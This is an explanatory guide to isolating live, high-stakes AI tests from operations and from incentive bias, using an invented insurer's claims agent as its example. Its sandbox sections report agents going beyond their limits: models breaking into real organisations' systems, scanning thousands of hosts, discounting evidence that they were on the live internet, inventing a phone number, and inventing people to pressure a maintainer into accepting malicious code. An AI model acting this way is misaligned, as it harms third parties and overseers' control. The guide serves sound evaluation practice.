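# Testing AI on live, high-stakes work: keeping tests separate from operations and free of incentive bias

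## What live, high-stakes testing is, and the designs to choose from

Organisations usually test an AI system before handing work to it. Most of these tests use invented tasks or questions with known answers, and the result has few consequences outside the test. In live, high-stakes testing, the cases come from a working business, the system may be able to pay out money or change a customer's record, and managers will use the score to decide whether to sign a contract or shrink a team. The test has to resemble the real work for its result to carry over, but that makes it harder to keep the two separate. Without that separation, the test may harm customers, and people with an interest in the result may distort it.

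An *evaluation* is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, run to inform a decision. *Operational use* is use in which the system's output affects real customers, money, systems or staff. A *live task* is real work still in progress, rather than a past or invented task. An activity can be both an evaluation and operational use, as when Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and Andon Labs had Claude manage a small office shop with real customers and real money. It can also be operational use alone. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's use of AI agents (systems that take a chain of actions through software tools) to search for security flaws in the Firefox browser. The setting and output were real, but the main aim was to ship fixes rather than to find out what the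 agents could do.

Because purpose separates a test from operational use, someone has to write the purpose down in advance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. A business "pilot" that nobody has tied to a decision is operational use.

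A test can have two kinds of stakes. One is the harm a mistake could do to the business or to third parties such as customers. The other is the effect of the test result on somebody's job, pay or contract. A test can easily have one without the other. For example, a test on last year's files puts no customer's money at risk, but it can still decide whether a whole team keeps its jobs. Moving a test away from live work therefore protects customers but leaves much of the *incentive bias*, which is the error that enters a measurement because someone, or the tested system itself, gains or loses by the result.

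The example used throughout is an invented insurer that handles 2,000 household claims a month. Its claims handlers make a serious error on 4% of them, such as paying a claim that the policy excludes or refusing one that it covers. A serious error costs £900 on average, so the insurer loses £72,000 a month to 80 errors. A vendor offers a claims agent that reads the file, checks the policy and settles the claim. Each percentage point of error costs £18,000 a month, so the insurer needs a fairly exact error rate for the agent, and "roughly as good as our staff" is not enough. The handlers' jobs and the vendor's contract depend on the test, so nearly everyone who could help measure that rate has a preference about the result.

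### Two directions of trouble

A test spills into operations when something evaluators set up for measurement reaches a real person or system. In AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, the agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They stopped both rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening Apple's review queue, but in the actual run the agent invented a phone number to fill in Apple's form. The researchers found this only when they reviewed the logs later, and Apple approved the app anyway. During 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into the systems of outside organisations, which the section on isolation describes.

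For the insurer, the equivalent would be a settlement letter sent to a customer during a test. The customer would have no way of knowing that the letter was only part of the test.

The business can also distort the test, which is much harder to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong. The most common form is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases or people in a test differ from those left out. Suppose that 1,500 of the insurer's monthly claims are simple and handlers get 2% of them wrong, while the other 500 are complicated and handlers get 10% wrong. That makes 80 errors in 2,000 claims, or 4% overall. Now a cautious manager lets the agent try only simple claims, and it gets 3% wrong. The agent makes 50% more errors than the staff do on simple claims, but it looks like an improvement when compared with their overall rate of 4%. Giving it all 1,500 simple claims would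 add 15 errors a month and cost an extra £13,500.

Past decisions can determine which cases have outcomes to test against. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. A court wants to predict which defendants will fail to appear, but only defendants whom a judge released had the chance to fail. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are seen only in cases that staff chose to investigate. Insurance records have the same gap. If handlers look for fraud only in claims that seem odd, then "no fraud found" in the rest of the archive mostly means that nobody looked. The test will mark an agent wrong for flagging one of those claims, even though the agent may be right.

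Once the system acts, it can also change the outcome meant to show whether it was right. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this effect, describes predictions that change what they predict, and so become self-defeating or self-fulfilling. Suppose the agent marks an honest claim as suspicious. The insurer asks for more receipts, the customer gives up, and the insurer records the claim as withdrawn. In the records, this looks much like a correct suspicion. The insurer can't look up what would have happened otherwise, because each claim gets only one decision.

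The people involved can also affect the results. A handler who fears for her job can pass the agent the worst files, or let through a mistake she would have caught for a colleague. The vendor can put its best engineers on the account until the contract is signed. Software developers have withheld tasks from a productivity trial for their own reasons, as the section on workers discusses. None of this requires much bad faith, but a score from a working business reflects both the system's ability and the conditions around it. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, warn that evaluators who have not first mapped the setting will credit or blame the model for the effects of workflow constraints or incentive structures.

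### Five designs

Evaluators can choose from five broad designs. They can score the system on a *held-out set* of past cases, kept from everyone who builds or tunes it. They can run it in a *sandbox*, a computing environment where customers and records are simulated and nothing inside can reach real systems or people. In *shadow running*, called a silent trial in medicine, the system works on live cases and the evaluators record its output, but nobody uses it. A *limited live trial* lets the system act on some real cases, with caps on losses and rules for when to stop. In *monitored full use*, the system does the job while the organisation keeps measuring its performance.

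| Design | What it can measure | What it cannot measure | Who bears the risk | Which incentives act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring on held-out past cases | Accuracy on real files, in large numbers and cheaply | Reactions of customers and staff; new kinds of case; results of decisions that nobody took | Almost nobody, unless the files leak | The vendor gains by seeing or guessing the cases; whoever picks the cases and settles the right answers can tilt the score |
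| Simulation in a sandbox | Whole chains of actions; rare or dangerous situations; deliberate attacks | Behaviour of real customers, where software plays them; quirks of the real systems | Nobody, as long as the isolation holds | Whoever builds the simulation can make it easy; the vendor can tune to it; the system may recognise a test |
| Shadow running | Accuracy and speed on the current mix of cases; disagreement with staff | Effects of the system's own actions | Customers run the same risk as before, and their data passes through one more system | Handlers know that a possible replacement is working on their cases, and may work differently |
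| Limited live trial | Effects of the system's actions; customers' reactions; actual costs | Rare errors, small differences and slow effects | Customers in the trial, and the business up to the cap | Staff can steer cases and choose when to step in; the vendor can give the trial unusual attention |
| Monitored full use | Rare errors; slow decline; effects on staff skills and workload | What would have happened without the system, once nobody works without it | All customers, the business and its staff | The managers who bought the system and the vendor who wants a renewal often supply the figures |

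Engineers who release software in stages use these designs in much the same order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, goes from held-out scenarios to simulation, shadow mode, a "canary" (a release to a small share of the traffic) and then full deployment. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which concerns software that picks an agent's route through a piece of work, has no separate simulation stage. Its protocol starts with replays of past cases, followed by shadow mode, low-risk tasks under hard limits on cost and delay, and a randomised comparison if the organisation can manage one. It also recommends fixing the acceptance criteria before testing and splitting results by type of work, because an average can hide the fact that a system helps with one kind of task and does harm in another, as with the insurer's simple and complicated claims.

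This is mostly custom, and there is little evidence that each stage is useful. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides some. The experiment put a robot through six rounds of upgrades and was repeated with 15 random seeds. Shadow running revealed 40% of the upgrade regressions (faults introduced by a new version) that sandbox testing alone had missed. Rollback to the old version worked in 79.8% of the scenarios where the new one went wrong after activation. The robot and its tasks were simulated, so the 40% figure can't be assumed to hold elsewhere, such as in an insurance office. The reason for a second stage still applies there, because a sandbox contains only the conditions its builders thought to include.

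The designs also differ in how much data they yield, and the distant ones have a larger advantage here than people tend to expect. Suppose the insurer scores the agent on 2,000 past claims and finds 80 errors. The usual 95% interval for the error rate then runs from about 3.2% to 4.9%. If the insurer instead lets the agent settle 5% of a month's claims, it gets 100 claims, and four errors among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting each new version's release at 1% to 5% while monitoring success, escalation and error rates. A 1% release gives a company of that size a large sample, but would give the insurer only 20 claims a month.

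### How far from live work

Each step closer to live work adds people whom the test could harm and people who could distort its results. The staged order therefore suggests using the design furthest from live work that can still answer the question, though this rule is an inference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives similar advice. It recommends that most safety-critical networks run the new system in shadow first and send real traffic through it "only after risk is bounded".

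Applying this rule depends mainly on the question being asked. Holmes and colleagues recommend that an organisation sort its questions early into those that a model's outputs can settle and those that require watching the system in use. Past claims are enough to test whether the agent reads an exclusion clause correctly, but they can't show whether customers understand its letters or appeal more often against its refusals. The choice of design also depends on what the system can do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a small share of live traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. For one that can modify records or set off other processes, it favours shadow running or a mode in which a person approves each action. The stricter advice applies to the claims agent because it pays out money.

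A serious objection to the rule is that distant designs miss what matters in real use, and the score doesn't show it. Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that a correct output may still need so much checking by staff that an expected saving turns into extra work. Accuracy figures don't measure that checking.

The best evidence for the objection comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on ten written medical scenarios. Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 members of the British public worked through the same scenarios, some with one of the models and some with whatever they would normally use at home. Those with a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, and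 did worse than those without one. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out part of what the model needed. Scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with these results. When simulated patients replaced the participants, the models scored better, and the results tracked the human ones only weakly. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. But the failure lay in the exchange between person and model, and a policyholder who writes only "water came through the ceiling" will produce the same kind of exchange.

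Customer service shows a smaller gap of the same kind. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from a standard test that normally uses a language model for that role. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were polite, supplied their details up front and rarely pushed back. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of the messages from people.

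The insurer can't correct a simulated score by simply subtracting fourteen points, because the size and direction of the error vary. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on similar retail tasks, the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation also underestimated the agent on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. These errors matter to the insurer, which cares about differences as small as one point.

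The objection holds for simulated people, but it weakens the rule itself much less, because both studies exposed the failure with designs that stop well short of live work. Volunteers acted out a scenario. Nobody in the medical study was ill and nobody in the customer-service study had a flight to change, so no patient or customer was at risk. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) calls such a stand-in a proxy scenario, which keeps the features of the real situation that seem relevant and replaces the rest with safer conditions. Testing with people is still cheaper than discovering failures through policyholders, though the paper acknowledges that it is slower and more expensive than running scripts.

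Live tests also have limitations. Kapoor and colleagues argue for tests in real settings but acknowledge that such tests are hard to repeat, cannot cleanly rank systems, and may show that a system can succeed once without showing how often it will. Their app run cost about $1,000 and produced one app. Apple's approval was little evidence of quality either, since the published app had a sound switch that did nothing. Similarly, an absence of complaints would not prove that an insurer had settled claims correctly.

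Zhou and colleagues list role-playing among the weaknesses of their study, however. A volunteer with an imaginary leak has no ruined carpet and no reason to exaggerate what it cost. To learn what people do when their own money is involved, the insurer will have to put some real claims through the agent, which the rule permits. For everything else, Zhou and colleagues suggest a workable compromise, which is to compare agents broadly in simulation, have people repeat a smaller set of tasks ranging from easy to hard, and report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. With any of the five designs, testers can similarly do most of the measuring far from live work, check a sample one step closer, and treat a disagreement between the two as a finding about the test. For the claims agent, that measuring can start with files the insurer has already closed.

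## Building a held-out test set from real work

The insurer has years of closed claims to test the agent on, but the vendor may have used some of them to build it. The insurer therefore needs a held-out set of claims that the vendor has not used. Experts also need to work out the right answers afresh, because the handlers decided 4% of the claims wrongly. If the handlers' decisions were the answer key, an agent that copied them all would get a perfect score, 4 percentage points higher than an agent that decided every claim correctly.

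### Which claims go in

The insurer should write down its sampling rule before anyone looks at the claims. For example, it could number every household claim opened in March and draw 400 at random. This stops a manager from favouring the easy files.

A random draw can still contain many near copies. One storm may produce 300 similar roof claims, and an agent that is good at roofs will look better than it is. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in coding tests. It draws tasks from 41 repositories, each holding a project's code and change history, and takes at most 100 from any one, so that skill with a single project can't dominate the score. An insurer that caps storm claims this way has to weight them back up when it calculates its overall error rate, so that they count in proportion to their share of its real work.

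Every test claim should also be newer than all the data used to build the agent, including the underlying language model's training text and any files the vendor used for tuning. The vendor has to freeze the agent before the test month begins. If it later retunes the agent on newer files, the insurer needs newer claims. Claims should be dated by when the customer opened them, because the vendor could have seen part of a long-running file before the insurer closed it.

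Splitting by date can also introduce a selection effect. If the insurer takes recent claims that have already closed, it gets mostly quick, simple ones, because the disputed claims are still open. Handlers make far more errors on complicated claims, so leaving out half of those would lower their overall error rate from 4% to about 3.1% even if their work hadn't improved. It is safer to pick a month and wait until nearly all of its claims have closed.

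### How many claims

Suppose the agent gets 20 of the 400 claims wrong, an error rate of 5%. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 1.09 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 2.1 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9% to 7.1%. The handlers' 4% is well inside this range, so the insurer can't tell whether the agent would save money or lose it. At £18,000 a point, the difference between the two ends of the range is more than £75,000 a month.

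A set of 400 claims is still large enough to reject a bad agent. If the agent got 40 wrong, the range would be about 7% to 13%, and the handlers would clearly be better. But to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate from 4%, the insurer would need about 3,200 claims, even if it knew the handlers' rate exactly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this type of calculation, called a power analysis, when evaluators choose a test.

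The insurer receives 3,200 claims in less than two months, so it can easily collect enough for the test set. Most of the work is in determining the correct answers. At 20 minutes a claim, one expert would need more than 1,000 hours.

### Removing clues

The agent should see each file as it stood when the handler made the decision. The insurer must remove later letters, payments and complaints, along with less obvious clues such as a folder name or a transfer to the fraud team. An easy check is to test whether a simple program can predict the outcome from only the folder name and the length of the file. If it does much better than chance, the file probably contains a clue unrelated to the merits of the claim.

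Such clues can easily survive, as they did in SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from changes that programmers had already made to real software. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the test after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In the insurer's test, an agent could similarly find the payment record and copy the amount.

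### Settling the right answers

*Adjudication* means experts decide the correct answer to a case without knowing which answer came from the AI. For the insurer, two senior handlers could read each file separately, and a third could settle disagreements. If the policy wording supports either decision, they should record both as acceptable before the agent runs.

A few mistakes in the answer key can ruin a comparison between similar error rates. Suppose the adjudicators get 2% of claims wrong, the only choice is to pay or refuse, and their mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. An agent with a true error rate of 4% would then appear to get 5.8% wrong, because the test would mark 2% of its correct decisions as errors. The insurer should therefore score the handlers' original decisions against the same key, instead of comparing the agent's test score with a 4% error rate for the handlers taken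 from another source.

SWE-Bench Pro had much larger errors, despite careful checking. It has 1,865 tasks. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held out, and 276 come from private code that Scale AI, the company behind the test, bought from startups. Each task has a written description and a set of automated tests that the new code must pass. People reviewed both, and the builders dropped any task whose known solution didn't pass the tests every time.

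In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for an older test set whose contents had leaked into models' training data. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), while human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and others were so weak that unfinished work could pass. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

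The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Many of those passes may be due to weak tests, and some of the rest to remembered or copied solutions. This makes a score of 80% hard to interpret. The audit didn't cover the held-out and commercial tasks, but they went through much the same process and may well have the same faults.

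OpenAI attributes the faults partly to programmers having written the task descriptions and tests for colleagues who could discuss them. Claims files have the same weakness. A note saying "as agreed with Jean on the phone" was enough for the handler, but an agent or an adjudicator can't tell from it what was agreed. The insurer should look for such gaps before scoring. If it rechecks only the claims the agent apparently got wrong, every correction will favour the agent, so the insurer should also recheck a random sample of the apparent successes.

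Some work, such as a letter explaining a refusal, has no single right answer. Experts can judge such work by comparing two versions without knowing who wrote them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used this method on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built 1,320 tasks from their own work, and a task took an expert seven hours on average. The researchers published 220 of the tasks and had other professionals compare AI and human work on them, which took over an hour per comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons.

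Graders agreed with one another in only 71% of comparisons, so a single grader's verdict is weak evidence. Some could probably also guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. The insurer can make guessing harder by putting both decisions into the same letter template, though a handler may still recognise a colleague's phrasing.

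GDPval is still in use, sometimes without professional graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to compare the two pieces of work without showing it who produced each, and balanced the order in which they appeared. This is much cheaper, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that their own automated grader agreed with human experts only 66% of the time, and they don't consider it a full substitute for expert grading. The 220 published tasks no longer work as a hidden test set, since developers can train on them.

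### Who may see the set

As few people as possible should have access to the claims and answers, and none of them should work for the vendor. The insurer should run the agent itself and log every time someone opens the files or scores a version. If the agent uses a language model hosted by another company, each scoring also sends that company the claims, so the contract has to forbid the company from keeping the claims or training on them.

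Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 main problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except that it would not get solutions to a planned holdout of 50 problems. Epoch, a research institute, admitted that it had not explained its relationship with OpenAI clearly enough, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. In a reply on the LessWrong page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

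The dispute mattered because OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25% for its o3 model, when most rivals scored around 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch published a result of about 10% in April 2025. Two runs can differ in the model version, the tools, the computing budget or the problems included, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the answers.

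A later model, GPT-5 Pro, however, did better on problems OpenAI had not seen than on those it had. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, and Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of those were among the 20 held back. That is 25% of the unseen problems and 11% of the others, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. The numbers are very small, though, and they are not evidence about the earlier o3 score.

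On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the set that addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting or removing them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 remaining problems, twelve of them public, and states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. For its newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch offers the solution-checking programs for a fee, on uniform terms and with no exclusive access, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on that collection. An insurer can avoid disputes over access by paying for its own test set and putting the access rules in writing.

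### How leakage shows

The usual sign of leakage is that an agent does much better on old cases than on new ones. Suppose the claims agent gets 2% wrong on 400 claims that predate its tuning, but 6% wrong on 400 that came later. The 95% margin on that four-point difference is about 2.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The newer claims might be harder, but the insurer can check this by comparing the human handlers' error rates on the two groups. If the handlers got 4% wrong in both, leakage becomes the more likely explanation.

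Without such a control, a gap is hard to interpret. In SWE-Bench Pro's original results, GPT-5 at its high setting solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of company code. That is plausible, but models that had seen the public code in training would produce the same pattern. The public repositories' licences discourage commercial use in training but can't technically prevent it. The 858 held-out tasks, which the researchers reserved for future checks of this kind, would make a fairer comparison because they mirror the public set.

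### Wear from repeated scoring

A hidden set becomes less useful each time someone scores a system on it, even if nobody opens a file. Suppose the vendor submits 20 versions of the agent, all with a true error rate of 5%, and their mistakes are independent. The luckiest version will typically make about 12 errors on the 400 claims, or 3%. It would seem to beat the handlers, although it is no better than the other 19. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the effect of picking the best one is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

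Detailed feedback speeds this up. If the insurer tells the vendor which 20 claims went wrong, the vendor can fix those 20 without improving the agent on anything else. Even sharing only the total number of errors can reveal answers. If a new version changes its decision on only one claim and the total falls by one, the vendor learns the correct decision for that claim.

The insurer should therefore give the vendor a separate practice set for tuning, then score the agent on the hidden set once, after the vendor has stopped changing it. If the insurer must allow a second attempt, it should agree to this in advance and report only whether the agent met the required standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators who refine a test over several rounds to record what they changed, why, and how the result changed. Without these controls, repeated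 runs add up quickly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* lists more than 120 runs on FrontierMath, 32 of them with GPT-5.

Once the planned scorings are over, or the answers have reached the vendor, the insurer should retire the set and turn it into practice material. It can build a replacement from the 2,000 new claims it receives each month, paying only for the adjudication. Public coding tests are harder to replace. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes two approaches: SWE-rebench keeps extracting new tasks from public repositories, and DeepSWE has 113 original tasks whose solutions never went into the public code.

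### When a hidden set measures the wrong mix

Keeping test cases secret doesn't help if they reward the wrong skills. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by simulating a market. Language models made decisions for six AI developers, the funders and the regulator, while 51 groups of customers followed fixed rules. They measured the gap between each benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matched most closely. When they replaced public benchmarks with private ones, the gap narrowed on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened on the three covering instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

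The gap widened because the private versions weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. The clinical benchmark, for instance, mainly tested knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the developers had already concentrated their investment. Scores rose without the models becoming more useful to customers. In a control condition with identical weights, the consistent pattern disappeared.

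Dave and colleagues stress that the simulation doesn't predict any real market. They set the benchmark weights by hand, calculated customer satisfaction with a formula, and didn't test whether any real benchmark shifts credit in this way. When they added a benchmark of specialist knowledge to the starting set, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. The simulation also leaves out businesses that test products themselves before buying, as the insurer is doing. It does suggest that drawing the practice claims and the hidden claims by the same rule would be an easy precaution against the vendor tuning the agent for a different mix of work.

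### Replaying recorded conversations

OpenAI's "production evaluations", which its researchers also call deployment simulation, draw their mix of cases directly from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, finalised the instructions for the automated graders and estimated how often each kind would occur. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations to check the forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Because the conversations are real, the model has few cues that it is being tested.

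Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked.

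This is useful for rare misbehaviour but far too coarse for the insurer, since a factor of two around 4% runs from 2% to 8%. The sample also includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files. A claims test without attachments would lack photographs and repair invoices, which are most of the evidence. Since OpenAI may train on data from the same users, anyone who copies the method has to keep the replay sample out of training.

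Replay becomes harder once the system does more than write replies. A claims agent looks up policies and issues payments, and if it makes a request that the handler never made, the recording has no response to it. In about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another language model supply the missing responses. They didn't want to connect the unreleased model directly to live systems, because it could have caused the damage they were trying to forecast during the test itself. This simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only access to some services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

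## Isolating the test environment from real systems

A claims agent looks up policies, writes to customers and pays out money, so the insurer needs to test it in a sandbox that replaces or blocks every route to the outside. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, all reported tests in which agents acted on real systems. Those tests measured hacking skill, which is far from household insurance, but several of the causes were mundane, such as an open connection or a badly chosen name.

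### What has to be separate

The insurer's sandbox needs six boundaries, and most of the checks on them are cheap enough to repeat before every run.

| Boundary | In the insurer's sandbox | Check before a run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The agent's machine can reach the simulated policy, email and payment services and nothing else | Try to reach outside addresses from that machine; every attempt should fail |
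| Credentials | Passwords and keys work only in the sandbox and expire after the run | Search the files and settings for real keys; try the test keys on the real systems, where they should fail |
| Data | Copies of claims carry invented names, addresses and bank details | Search the copies for any real customer's details |
| Payments | A fake payment service records each instruction and returns a confirmation | Send a £1 payment and confirm that the bank receives nothing |
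| Names | Invented repair firms and brokers have no real counterparts | Look up every company name and web domain again |
| Other runs | Each run starts from a clean copy | Leave a marker file in one run and look for it in the next |

When one boundary misses something, another can stop it. For example, a photographed invoice in a claim file may still show a real plumber's phone number after the insurer has replaced the customer's details. If the agent tries to ring the plumber to confirm the price, only the network boundary stops the call.

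The insurer can easily invent contacts that don't match real ones if it doesn't insist on realistic details. Internet standards reserve domain endings such as .test and .example, which nobody can register, and Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, reserves blocks of phone numbers for use in drama. An invented plumber with a .test address and one of these phone numbers can't be mistaken for a real one.

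Many testers run agents in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, but this only partly isolates the test from real systems. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, which summarises an article by Ava Callegari, lists what else a sandbox needs: minimal permissions, a divided network, control of outgoing traffic, throwaway credentials, live supervision, tamper-resistant logs and a person who can stop the run.

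Information can also leak into the sandbox. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Usernames, folder names and old log files can all reveal such information. They may also help an agent recognise that it is in a test, a problem covered in the section on how systems respond to the stakes.

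### Internet access by mistake

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

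All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking ability for AI developers. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that the model had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were online.

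This false statement was probably worse than saying nothing. The models mostly treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its next step would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Software that it put online ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, including one at a security company.

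In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular's engineers normally check invented names against existing companies and websites, but the domain was little known and they missed it. They had given the models the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed within the simulation.

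This failure required an open connection, a matching name and a model that couldn't easily reach its intended target, all at once. This helps explain why it was so rare and why it typically appeared only after hundreds of steps. Fixing any one of these causes would probably have prevented it.

But a better name would not have prevented the other two incidents. In one, an internal research model couldn't reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company whose name was unrelated to the exercise. It stopped by itself after concluding that the system was real. Only closing the connection would have prevented all three.

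Anthropic acknowledges that neither organisation had properly checked the routes to the internet beforehand, and that both could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Some of the runs dated from April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed it either.

Another of Irregular's customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular notified it on 29 July about a test Irregular had been running on OpenAI's models, in which the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The instructions again ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration provided it. The model broke into the real website and operated it using credentials it had found. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way. One evaluator's mistake can therefore affect several developers.

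Irregular's published account traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic's describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Irregular may be referring only to the clash of names, the incident its account focuses on. A shared record of how each test was set up would resolve the discrepancy.

It is also unclear how much the models are to blame. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. By September, its investigation had found two recurring problems in the models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The models discounted evidence that they were on the live internet, and they would take potentially harmful actions to finish a task. Both explanations can be true, but whoever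 runs a test controls the sandbox far more directly than the model's judgement, so the sandbox has to work even if that judgement is poor.

Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that Meta has also disclosed incidents involving its coding model, but gives no details.

### Internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a real attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do at their best. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving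 it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but several cases came close to causing it, and preventing it depended on somebody being alert.

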